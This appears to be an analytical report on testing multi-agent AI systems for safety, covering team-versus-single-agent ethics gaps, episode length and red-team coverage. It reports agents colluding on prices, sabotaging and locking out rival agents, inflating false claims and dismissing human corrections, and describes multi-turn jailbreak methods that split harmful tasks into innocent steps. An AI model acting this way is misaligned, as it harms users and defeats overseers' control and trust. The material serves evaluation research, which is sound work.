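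Finding the cause of a natural failure is harder. *MAESTRO* (2026), which describes a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports that failed runs often finish without any error signal and that AI graders can disagree about what went wrong. When testers introduce a fault deliberately, they know the cause, so they can use it to test diagnostic tools. The benchmark in *When Agentic Executions Fail* removes the fault labels from the records and scores tools on whether they find the fault. The insurer could check its own monitoring in the same way before relying on it.

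### Twelve tasks, alone and in a team

All of this costs more than testing agents one at a time, and is worth the expense only if teams can behave worse than their members. The most direct evidence that they can comes from *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators. The researchers gave the same 12 tasks to a single agent and to a team of agents running on the same model. Each task set a business goal against an ethical one.

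Ten of the tasks took place in a simulated consultancy, where AI managers, specialists and interns emailed each other and wrote a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based each client's request on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company, such as the case over Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several coding agents built software. One program had to recommend news articles from a collection in which false articles tended to attract more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

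They ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. Seven AI models from several companies graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, while a program scored the software by counting views, false articles, costs and missed sepsis cases. "Ethics" here means only how well the proposals follow the principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models. All scores run from 0 to 1.

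With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents. In a task called Loan Profit, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans. It notes that its most profitable borrowers are often poorer households and minority customers who refinance and pay late fees. A single agent refused to target these people and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances, scoring 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business. The team scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business, Shen and colleagues report in a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog. Its plan targeted areas with household incomes below 45,000 dollars, offered loans with automatic refinancing, and included paperwork to defend the scheme against regulators.

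Refusals account for only about 22% of the gap in ethics scores, even though single agents refuse more often and a refusal earns a nearly perfect score. On the graders' original scale of 1 to 7, single agents led by 2.92 points overall and by 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal. Crowdworkers who read 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them also rated single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 against 0.38 for teams. Their ratings agreed only moderately with the AI graders' (a rank correlation of 0.57), and only one person rated each proposal. The individual ratings are therefore shaky, but the gap between the two groups is large.

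The records suggest two causes. When a manager splits up a job, the pieces often omit the ethical constraint. In one run of the news task, one agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher if they were more likely to be false. Of the team's top 50 articles, 88% were false, compared with 20% for the single agent. The other cause is that agents do not take up each other's objections. In the consultancy, agents did not reply to colleagues who raised ethical concerns, and stopped including them in emails. In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the code without checking whether it conflicted with their own code.

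Testing the model alone on the whole task would miss both problems, however many times the testers repeated it. But the experiment is a stress test for one kind of failure, and its scores do not show how often such failures would happen in an ordinary office. Shen and colleagues chose tasks in which the goals conflict, and in the software tasks no program could meet both goals.

### Larger teams and newer models

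Shen and colleagues also built 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, with different hierarchies, mixes of roles and email contacts. The structure made little difference; the share of agents told to ignore ethics mattered more. In the software tasks with Opus 4.1, teams of two, four and eight agents scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85 for ethics, compared with about 0.95 for a single agent. A team of two would have been enough to reveal the drop, which is useful for testers with small budgets.

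The choice of model had a much larger effect. With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between single agents and teams shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.142, because single agents and teams improved equally, both recommending fewer false articles than with Opus 4.1. A developer who had seen only the consultancy results might have concluded that the new model had solved the problem.

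Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, repeated the two software tasks and ten consultancy tasks with five Claude models. In the sepsis task, they compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, and measured the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 points with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 points with Opus 4.1 and 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. Yet on another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five. Neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task reliably predicts how a team will do on another task. This is only a partial replication, because the two studies share authors and sepsis data, and every model comes from Anthropic.

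Srinivasan and colleagues also tried to close the gap. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two of the models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification for the whole system with one agent that was responsible for meeting it and could change any file. A developer therefore cannot assume that a reviewer agent is an effective safeguard, and has to test the system with the reviewer in place.

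Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap between teams and single agents with two OpenAI models, but the reasons are not very reassuring. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini's teams often failed to send or format their emails correctly. When Shen and colleagues graded the models against OpenAI's published principles instead of Anthropic's, they found differences in only some scenarios, including Loan Profit.

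A team can even be safer than one agent if a member refuses. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (2026) examined pipelines in which a planner passes steps to an executor. The planner protected against harmful requests mainly by refusing them, and turning a request into steps did not make it safer. Comparing a single agent with a team is difficult because a pipeline changes the wording of a request as well as the number of agents, and presenting a harmful request as routine work made GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models comply more often. To separate the two effects, testers can give a single agent the reworded request. For the insurer, this would mean testing the payment agent on messages that the approval agent actually sends, which is hardly more expensive than testing it on invented ones.

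A single agent is not always a safe baseline either. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) compares six models alone and in teams where one agent delegates to another. Alone, Claude refused 59% of 49 hazardous tasks and GPT refused 24%. A team that matched Claude's refusal rate would still fail to refuse about four tasks in ten.

### Where failures begin

While the experiments with conflicting goals concern one kind of failure, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines failures at ordinary tasks such as programming. Failure rates ranged from 41% to 86.7%, depending on the system. The researchers sorted the failures in 1,642 records from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types. They attributed 44.2% of failures to the design of the system, for instance when agents needlessly repeated steps. Another 32.3% arose between agents, for instance when one withheld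 information or ignored what another had written. The remaining 23.5% came from poor checking or from stopping too early.

Failures that arise between agents made up 32.3% of the total, and tests of individual agents would probably miss most of them. The share that calls for a system-level test may be larger, because a badly designed division of roles can go unnoticed until the agents work together. However, the models in these records are now old, and a failed programming task is not necessarily a harm. The 32.3% is also a share of failures, so it does not show how often a particular system will fail.

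*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applies the same 14 types to three small open models. Coordination failures appeared in 67.8% of conversations before training designed to improve collaboration, and in 62.0% afterwards. These figures are not comparable with the 32.3%, because one conversation can contain several failures. Such training seems to reduce the problem only slightly, at least in models of this size.

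Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, traced errors through a sequence of three agents. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the problem after seeing that answer, and a critic reviews the result. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 multiple-choice questions about programming, logic and general exam subjects. He compared every agent's answer with the correct one, which showed where each error began and whether a later agent repaired it.

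The planner's error rate ranged from 0.8%, for Gemini on programming, to 40.5%, for GPT-4o on exam questions. Barrak concludes that this rate is the strongest predictor of whether the whole pipeline fails. The later agents rarely made a correct answer wrong, but how many errors they corrected depended on the questions and on the mix of models. On the logic questions, GPT-4o was wrong 28.6% of the time as planner, and using it in all three roles brought no net improvement. With Claude as executor and Gemini as critic instead, the final error rate fell to 19.4%. On the exam questions, three copies of GPT-4o did reduce errors, from 40.5% at the planning stage to 22.8% in the final answers.

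Barrak also changed how the agents passed on their work. A structured handoff, in which each agent's output has a fixed format and goes through a check, raised accuracy in 17 of 24 comparisons. For three Claude agents on programming questions, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. Both versions used the same model and differed only in the handoff, so a test of the model alone could not have predicted the change. The structured version cost two to three times as much as a single model and could take eight to ten times as long.

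This kind of tracing is easy with multiple-choice questions because every step has a right answer. Real claims don't come with right answers, but in the sandbox the insurer's testers have a file of true costs. They can check every agent's figure against it and see whether an error by the intake agent carries through to the payment.

### The cheapest test for each failure

The claims office could fail in many ways, and most of them do not require a test of all six agents.

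| Failure | Cheapest test that would reveal it | Why simpler tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The valuation agent reads "10.5K" on an invoice as "105K" | Single-agent test with the same figure in many formats | This is already the simplest test |
| The fraud and approval agents accept the same forged photograph | Probe that shows both agents the same forgeries separately | One agent's error rate does not reveal whether the other makes the same errors |
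| The approval agent overlooks a fraud warning in the claim file | Two-agent simulation with a suspicious claim | The fraud agent passes alone because it did write the warning |
| The approval agent approves claims while the fraud agent is down | Fault injection with the fraud agent switched off | In normal runs the fraud agent always responds |
| Repair prices drift upwards | Simulation of the price loop for at least eight rounds | No single step contains the error |
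| The team rejects valid claims to meet a savings target | Sandbox comparison of the team with a single agent | An agent alone has the whole task in view |
| Customers send documents that nobody anticipated | Pilot | The testers wrote the simulated documents |

A smaller test can require far fewer agent runs. If each simulated day brings 50 claims and six agents work on each claim, 200 episodes of thirty days contain 300,000 claims and require 1.8 million agent runs. Testing only for the price drift requires three agents, the price table and one damaged roof a day. Over the same number of days, that takes 18,000 runs, or 1% as many. The smaller test can show that runaway price drift is possible, but it does not give a realistic failure rate, because it lacks the 50 daily claims whose errors partly cancel out.

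Critics of system-level testing can object to more than its computing cost. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *Multi-Agent System Testing*, the number of possible interactions grows so fast that comprehensive testing is infeasible beyond small numbers of agents, and test environments may fail to capture the complexity of real deployments. Reid and colleagues largely accept this, writing in 2026 that existing methods rely on simplified simulations, which leave a wide gap between what testers evaluate and what happens after release.

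One proposal is to proceed in stages, starting with few agents and a limited range of actions, and adding complexity as trust in the controls grows. This controls the cost of testing fairly well, since a system that fails a cheap test never reaches the expensive one. It is less effective at addressing the differences between test and deployment. If the simulation and the sandbox share a wrong assumption about customers, their results will agree but be wrong. Only the pilot provides outside evidence, and the clerks who make it safe also change how the system behaves.

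Small tests can also miss failures that depend on scale. A team of two agents was enough to reveal the ethics gap in the software tasks, but it would hardly have exhausted the machine that 100 of Anthropic's proof-writing agents shared. Every smaller test in the table also starts from a failure that somebody has already thought of. A full sandbox run can reveal failures nobody anticipated, as long as the grader checks outcomes such as the bank ledger instead of looking for a particular mistake. This is the best reason to require some full runs before a pilot, even when every smaller test has gone well.

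The cost of testing also recurs whenever the developer changes the system, and repeating every test after each edit would be too expensive for most companies. A workable rule might require the cheap tests after every change and the full sandbox test after a change to the models, the tools or the connections between agents. Shen and colleagues' results support including models on that list, and Barrak's support including connections.

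## Long-running experiments: how long a test episode should last

A full sandbox test can pass an unsafe system if every episode stops too early. A seven-day test of the claims office would miss the failure there, no matter how many times the testers repeated it. Other failures begin in the first minute but take hours to spread or to do damage that a grader would count.

Suppose a team of agents works continuously, and a certain failure cannot start during the first six hours, perhaps because the agents' memory files have to fill up first. After that, it occurs at a constant rate of 0.05 per hour, or about a 5% chance each hour. An episode of T hours, where T is at least 6, contains the failure with probability 1 − e^(−0.05 × (T − 6)). That probability is 0% for a six-hour episode, 10% for eight hours, 26% for 12 hours, 59% for 24 hours and 88% for 48 hours.

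A developer who ran a million four-hour episodes would report a failure rate of zero. That rate would be correct for four-hour runs, and more episodes would make it more precise, but it would not show how often the system fails when it runs overnight.

The formula needs a delay and a rate, and a developer knows neither before testing. Experiments published in 2026 give a rough idea of the delays, which range from minutes to days.

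### Trouble in the first rounds

Price-fixing between agents can start almost at once. In one of its August multi-agent experiments, Anthropic had three to eight agents compete on price, each paying the same wholesale price and aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one proposed in round 1 that they avoid a price war and divide up the market, and by round 3 they had agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed the direct channels, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

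Copies of one model also tend to make the same choice at the same moment. In another experiment, 30 agents started together on building a computer game, and 18 of them gave their first code branch the same name. The duplicate names did little harm, but the same tendency was more damaging when agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second, and one run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Adding agents to a test is probably a better way to find this kind of failure than running it for longer.

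A single discussion was enough to show another weakness. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts they all knew pointed to the wrong option, and the facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. Over 400 episodes per model, groups running on Claude Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent given all the facts was right nearly every time.

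### Four hours over one server

In the most informative experiment on timing, Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting orders. Each had to rewrite the same server software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

With every model, the agents quickly took each other's changes for deliberate obstruction. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. A test of well under four hours would have been enough to see the sabotage, but the remaining time was needed to see how the conflict ended, which differed greatly between models. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, often with apologies and a request for a human to step in. In most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus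 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict did not end.

Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In some of the Mythos episodes, one agent first won by force through a lockout, then reversed it and agreed to a truce. If the testers had stopped such an episode after the lockout instead of running it for the full four hours, they would have recorded a victory by force rather than a truce. The grader therefore has to read the whole record. If the test defines harm as disabling a colleague's account, the harm still occurred despite the later truce.

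Dozens of episodes with the two older models had no outcome when the four hours ran out. Statisticians call such observations censored, because observation ended before the event. Another four hours might have brought truces, lockouts or continued conflict. A developer should report these episodes as unresolved after four hours, because counting them as passes would favor systems whose conflicts are slow to reach an outcome.

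A longer episode can also improve an agent's performance. In a separate experiment, a listener made ten to fifteen decisions based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report, and a listener that kept track could ignore the liar. At the highest rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. A test with only one decision would have given the listener little chance to identify the liar.

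### Work that piles up

Some failures are backlogs, which take time to form. Anthropic let teams of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game for 12 hours. The agents submitted changes to a shared code base, and each change then had to be merged with the rest. Teams of 80 agents opened 876 changes with Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6 but closed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. In the first half hour, the open changes would have looked like normal work in progress.

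The games were bad in every case. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5's agents shared files and still merged most of their changes.

Agents can also lose track of the work itself. Anthropic finished a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, but its early attempts failed. According to Martin and colleagues, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. Moving to the specialised tracking platform solved the problem. A short trial on a few statements might not have revealed the need for the platform.

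The AI Village, run by the research initiative AI Digest, is the longest public observation of a group of agents. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer for *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and now has 27 working eight hours a day. The agents come from several companies, communicate by group chat, email and shared documents, and pursue each goal for one to three weeks.

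The agents' memory system lets errors grow. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file. When the file becomes too long, the agent summarises it and continues from the summary. Agents tend to keep their conclusions in these summaries and drop their doubts. After a few rounds, "I think I checked the document" can become "the document has been checked", and other agents may then build on that claim.

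In one campaign in the Village, agents built a website that checks whether people qualify for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, probably an automatic one. The agents treated the reply as evidence that their tool was useful, and wrote into memory that all future messages should cite the reply. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut screening time by 90%. A grader who read only the first day's emails might have noticed only that the agents interpreted the refusal too optimistically.

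Human correction did not always help. In another incident, the agents spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated. When people told them it did not exist, the agents took the correction as an attempt to deceive them. Their written history of the Village later described this as a moment when they chose to trust their own experience.

The Village can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because its members and goals keep changing and nobody restarts it from a fixed state, so each incident happened only once. Kozobarich compares it to a field site. But its memory system suggests measuring episode length in memory updates instead of hours, since the number of updates matters more if errors grow through repeated summaries. A test that stops after 30 actions per agent ends before the first update, and one that stops after 60 includes only one.

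Failures in the Village can also happen quickly. When the agents were asked to think of uses for a tool that lets them call on humans, they took five minutes to turn a scavenger hunt into a worldwide scheme with time capsules, environmental sensors and an analytics dashboard. Agents may also stop working long before the episode ends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once quit 80 minutes early after promising to make progress, and the Village had to add automatic nudges for idle agents. The system that ran the 1,000-agent proof sent the lead agent 19 reminders of the time remaining. Testers need to include the same reminders as in deployment, because without them a 24-hour episode may contain only three hours of work.

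### Length in conversations

Chatbot testers faced the problem of test length earlier, because many of their tests consist of one question and one answer. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) recommends testing longer conversations. People extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that responds well to the first message may fail by the fifth. Business Standard gives the example of a user who presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation points to a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, which fails the test if any of its replies is inappropriate.

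If a single bad reply fails the whole conversation, a longer conversation is more likely to fail even if nothing escalates. A model with a steady 1% chance of a bad reply fails 5% of conversations with five replies and 39% of those with fifty.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that can use tools. Its automated attacker, STING, breaks a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and invents a character who might plausibly ask for them. It works through the steps in conversation and adapts when the agent refuses. Two other models judge whether the agent has refused and whether it has completed the step. The test set has 176 prompts, made from 44 harmful tasks worded four ways each. For each prompt, the attacker can try up to ten plans, each lasting up to ten turns.

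The researchers scored how much of each harmful task the agent carried out, from 0 to 100. Compared with a single direct request, STING raised the score of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 31.2 to 61.8 and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 16.0 to 32.3. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose only from 45.9 to 50.9. The comparison does not isolate the effect of length, because STING's score is the best of up to ten plans and so reflects more attempts. Using five plans instead of ten lowered the scores by only about 9%, which suggests that repetition explains a modest part of the gain. All the targets were single agents, and Petersen reports that the team hopes to develop a framework for multi-agent systems.

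Talokar and colleagues record which plan first succeeds on each prompt, and plot the share of prompts on which the attacker has succeeded after one plan, two plans and so on. Prompts on which all ten plans fail count as censored, like the unfinished conflicts over the server. The researchers then add up the shares to get a single number. Suppose an attacker has succeeded against one agent on 20%, 35% and 40% of prompts after one, two and three plans, and against another on 5%, 10% and 40%. The final rate is the same, but the sums are 0.95 and 0.55 because the first agent fails sooner. Testers of a multi-agent system could draw the same curve with hours or rounds in place of plans.

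Short tests do not always make a model look safer than long ones do. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the networking company Cisco, compared single-prompt attacks with attacks spread over a conversation on 15 commercial models. The attack success rate rose from about 18% to 73% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from the low single digits to nearly 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate on single prompts but the lowest rate in conversation, about 8%. A regulator therefore cannot estimate the result of a long test by multiplying the result of a short one by a standard factor.

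### What length does to the two kinds of threshold

In the Cisco results, whether a model meets a ratio threshold can depend on whether it is tested with single prompts or in conversation. If the limit were 1.1 times the rate of a baseline model, Nova 2 Lite, GPT-5.4 would meet it on single prompts but exceed it about threefold in conversation.

Delayed failures have a similar effect. Suppose the team's failures start after six hours and then occur at 0.05 per hour, while a single agent fails at a steady 0.01 per hour from the start. In four-hour episodes, the team never fails and the single agent fails 4% of the time, so the team looks much safer. In 24-hour episodes, the team fails 59% of the time and the single agent 21%, making the team 2.8 times as likely to fail.

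Episodes can also be too long for a ratio test. In ten-day episodes, the team fails virtually every time and the single agent fails 91% of the time. The ratio is just under 1.10, so the team passes again, because almost any system fails eventually. Longer episodes don't weaken an absolute threshold, because they can only raise the share of episodes that contain a failure. A ratio threshold would be better applied to the curves of first failures or the average time to first failure. That average is 26 hours for the team and 100 hours for the single agent, and the gap is visible at any episode length well past six hours.

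### Eight days in use

Tests are much shorter than some of the work that companies now give to agents. Business Today reports that Anthropic, when it released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, showed more than 1,000 agents developing a prototype operating system over eight days. That is 48 times as long as the four-hour episodes of the server conflict and 16 times as long as the 12-hour game-building runs. The September proof of Fermat's theorem took 11 days. A failure that takes three days to develop could have occurred in either project, but not in any of the August experiments that had a time limit.

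Testing at full length takes a lot of agent time. Rehearsing the operating-system project once, with 1,000 agents working for eight days, would take 192,000 agent-hours, about 133 times the 1,440 used for all 120 episodes of the server conflict with one model. Long tests also give agents more time to leave the sandbox. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic has temporarily stopped many evaluations that give models internet access, after incidents of its own.

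OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that testers may need to observe a system for a long time to detect rare failures, and describes longer interactions as an active focus of the company's evaluations. It also describes a technique that could make late failures easier to find. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. When a task involves tools, a separate model imitates their responses based on recorded ones.

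Testers could do the same with a multi-agent system by running it once for 100 hours, saving every file, memory and database, and then starting many short episodes from the saved state. A hundred episodes of ten hours each would bring the total run time to 1,100 hours, with 1,000 of them in the period when late failures can occur. The episodes can run at the same time, so the results would arrive within five days.

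All the continuations share one past, which limits what they can test. If the agents in the Village had never misread Heifer's email, no number of continuations from the following day would have produced the false claims. Testers therefore need several saved histories, and they have to make new ones after any change that would have altered the first 100 hours. The imitated environment also has to be convincing. OpenAI warns that inconsistent tool responses can reveal to a model that its environment is artificial.

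### Many short episodes or a few long ones

Suppose a developer can run the whole system for 2,400 hours. The developer could split that time into 600 episodes of four hours, 100 of 24 hours or 10 of 240 hours. The table gives the chance that at least one episode contains the failure.

| Failure | 600 × 4 hours | 100 × 24 hours | 10 × 240 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can occur from the start, once per 1,000 hours on average | 91% | 91% | 91% |
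| Cannot occur before hour 6, then once per 1,000 hours | 0% | 83% | 90% |
| Cannot occur before hour 100, then once per 1,000 hours | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| An early accident in 5% of episodes leads to harm at hour 20 | 0% | 99% | 40% |

If a failure is equally likely in every hour, the chance of observing it depends only on the total number of test hours. If it can occur only after a delay of d hours, the useful share of a T-hour episode is 1 − d/T. When an episode is four times as long as the delay, three-quarters of its hours are useful. Doubling its length raises the share only to seven-eighths and, for the same total hours, halves the number of episodes.

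The last row of the table shows the drawback of very long episodes, which is that a test can include only a few of them. When the course of an episode depends on something that happens early, such as which agent takes the lead or how an agent interprets one email, each episode shows only one of the possible outcomes. Ten episodes will often miss an accident that occurs in one out of twenty. Running few episodes also leaves a wide margin of error around any failure rate.

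A developer who does not know the delay would do best to split the budget. Half would cover 50 episodes of 24 hours, and the other half five episodes of 240 hours. This split has a 94% chance of catching the early accident and a 50% chance of catching the failure that appears only after 100 hours. Neither figure is the highest in its row, but the split has some chance of catching every failure in the table.

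### Rules for the minimum length

A *fixed minimum*, such as 24 hours, is the easiest rule to enforce, because an inspector can check the time stamps, and it would rule out five-minute tests. But the amount of activity in 24 hours varies between systems. A simulated month of insurance claims might take an afternoon to compute, while a team of agents that waits for slow tools could be idle for most of a day. The rule works better if it counts the steps at which errors accumulate, which are daily updates of the price table for the insurer and memory summaries for the Village. The minimum number of steps would have to differ between the two.

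Setting the episode length as a *multiple of the expected run* adapts the test to each system. At 1.5 times, an eight-day project would need a 12-day episode, and the extra days cover projects that overrun. But many systems have no planned end. The claims office will run until somebody switches it off, so there is no expected length to multiply.

For such systems, the relevant run is the time between resets. Suppose the insurer replaces its price table every seven days with fresh quotes from independent builders. The drift reaches 23% before each reset returns it to zero, so it never crosses the 25% threshold. An episode of ten or eleven days then covers the loop and a reset. This rule gives companies a reason to reset their systems more often, which makes the systems safer and also cheaper to test. But the reset has to clear everything that carries errors forward. The Village's agents kept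 notes in GitHub repositories and Google documents as well as in memory, so wiping only the memory files would leave much of what they had recorded.

Running a test until behaviour stops changing seems the most scientific rule, and it avoids wasting money on a system that has settled. The rule would suit the bug hunt in Anthropic's August experiments, in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. With Mythos Preview, the agents found 266 flaws over 27 million tokens at a roughly constant rate, so someone measuring that rate could have stopped much sooner.

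Ending a safety test once behaviour is stable has a serious flaw. If a failure takes six hours to appear, behaviour will be stable until then, and the testers will stop too early to see it. Stability can also be the failure itself, as when the sellers agreed on their minimum prices by round 3 and had little reason to change them.

The rule is more useful for extending a test than for ending one. The testers would complete the minimum length and continue if anything important were still changing, even if it did not yet count as a failure. In the claims office, no payment counts as a failure on day seven, but the price table has risen by 3% a day for a week, which is reason enough to continue the test. The growing pile of unmerged changes would likewise have been reason enough to extend the game-building teams' test past 12 hours.

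The minimum episode length seems best based on how long the system is expected to run between resets, with the episode extended while trends continue. Not every episode needs to be that long, since shorter ones and continuations from saved states can make up the rest of the sample. A rule could also limit how long a deployed system may run without a reset or human review to the length of the longest test episode it has passed. A company that had tested its agents for 24 hours could still attempt an eight-day project, but it would have to stop and check the work every day.

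## Adversarial experiments: how red-team coverage is defined and measured

A red team can find weaknesses only in the parts of the system it attacks, however long the agents run. A coverage percentage shows how much of the system was attacked only if the company states what it is a percentage of. For example, one week of attacks on the claims office could cover every agent and tool, a third of the message channels, and almost none of the sequences in which the agents can act.

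### The formula and its denominator

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, define coverage in a way that fits most of the sets a tester might choose:

Cov(X, O, W) = (number of items in O for which some test in X produced the evidence W) ÷ (number of items in O)

X is the collection of tests, O is the set of items to cover, and W is the rule for what counts as evidence that a test exercised an item. W matters most for things an agent must not do. If the fraud agent never touches the bank ledger during a test, it may be respecting a restriction or may have had no reason to open the ledger. Kahani and Bagherzadeh count a restriction as tested only if the record contains an explicit event, such as a refusal, a block or an attempted call.

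They define coverage as 100% when O, the set of declared restrictions, is empty. A company that declares no restrictions therefore scores 100%, which is a good reason for a rule to require the list of restrictions as well as the percentage.

They applied the formula to ten published workflows built with OpenAI's agent toolkit. The workflows contained 403 items to cover: 49 agents, 65 permitted pairs of an agent and a tool, 248 forbidden pairs, and 41 links that let one agent hand work to another. An AI model wrote requests meant to exercise each pair and link, with up to five tries per item. The requests exercised 45 of the permitted pairs and 31 of the links, according to the paper's tables (its abstract gives slightly different totals). Most of the misses were several handovers away from the first agent or involved specialists with overlapping roles. Agents attempted the forbidden call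 in 23 of the 248 forbidden pairs.

Forbidden pairs made up more than 60% of the list. A tester who checked only what the agents are supposed to do would have skipped these pairs and found none of the 23 breaches. Most pairs in the claims office would also be forbidden. If each of the six agents has two tools of its own, there are 12 tools and 72 agent-tool pairs, of which 60 are forbidden.

### Tools, harms and paths of action

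The most detailed published figures on tool coverage come from a test of single agents. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, gave a personal assistant access to 914 tools across 30 simulated services, such as email, calendars and payments. They define tool coverage after k paths as

C(k) = |U₁ ∪ U₂ ∪ … ∪ U_k| ÷ |T|

where U₁ is the set of tools the agent used in the first test, U₂ the set it used in the second, and so on, and T is the set of all available tools. The union sign ∪ means that a tool counts once, however many tests use it. If one test of the claims office uses four of the 12 tools and the next uses five, two of them the same, then C(2) is 7 ÷ 12, or 58%.

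X-AgentRed first has an AI model record what each tool needs and what it produces. It links two tools when the output of one can supply what the other needs, which gives a map with 29,367 links. The method then draws paths through the map and turns each one into a scenario in which a user makes a harmless request that could end badly. Jung and colleagues ran 250 scenarios on each of four models and counted a harmful outcome only if two AI graders both confirmed it.

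| Method | Average tool coverage | Scenarios that ended in harm | Tool calls per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-AgentRed | 41.5% | 19.2% | 23.2 |
| STAC | 13.9% | 10.5% | 7.8 |
| TRACE | 23.7% | 2.7% | 3.3 |

X-AgentRed had higher coverage and found more harm than the two earlier methods, STAC and TRACE, but its episodes were much longer and each configuration ran only once. TRACE covered more tools than STAC but found only about a quarter as many harmful scenarios. X-AgentRed's harm rate would have been 15 to 30 percentage points higher, depending on the model, if a verdict of harm from either grader had been enough instead of requiring both.

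Coverage is lower if the denominator is links instead of tools. Each planned path had at most 12 tools and 11 links, so the 250 paths for one model could include at most 2,750 of the 29,367 links, or 9%. If the denominator is every possible sequence of five tools, it is about 640 trillion, and no testing budget would cover a noticeable share.

The list of attack types is shorter. Jung and colleagues sort harms into ten kinds and their causes into twelve, which gives 120 combinations, so a run of 250 scenarios averages about two per combination. They balanced the scenarios across harms but set no quota for causes, so some combinations probably had none. A list of attack types also goes out of date. When someone discovers a new type, a company that had covered the whole list no longer has full coverage, even though its system and tests haven't changed.

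*FLARE* (Hui, Li et al., 2026) also measures path coverage, but counts only the permitted orders in which agents take turns. One of its 16 applications, which makes short videos with four agents, has one permitted order when the sequence is fixed and two when it is free, so one or two runs can cover them all. Across the 16 applications, FLARE covered an average of 96.9% of the permitted orders. A company that counts paths this way could truthfully report nearly complete coverage even if its tests covered almost none of the possible tool sequences.

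Paths are also useful for recording near misses. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) score how far an attempt gets along a harmful path, even if it fails.

### Thirty channels in the claims office

Each of the six claims agents can write to the other five, which makes 30 directed channels (6 × 5). Direction matters because a false message from the fraud agent to the approval agent could release a payment, while a false message in the other direction might do nothing.

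Suppose the red team sends manipulated claims through the office in the usual order, from intake to payment, and each agent confirms receipt to the one before it. The claims use five channels and the confirmations use another five. Every agent uses both of its tools. Agent coverage is 6 out of 6 and tool coverage is 12 out of 12, but channel coverage is 10 out of 30. One of the 20 untested channels runs directly from the intake agent to the payment agent, so text from a customer's document could reach the agent that moves the money without passing the approval agent.

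The insurer could test the remaining 20 channels, or block them in software and test that the blocks hold. Blocking is probably cheaper, and it makes the office safer. Neither option covers the price table, which is not a message channel, so the insurer has to add to the list every file that one agent writes and another reads.

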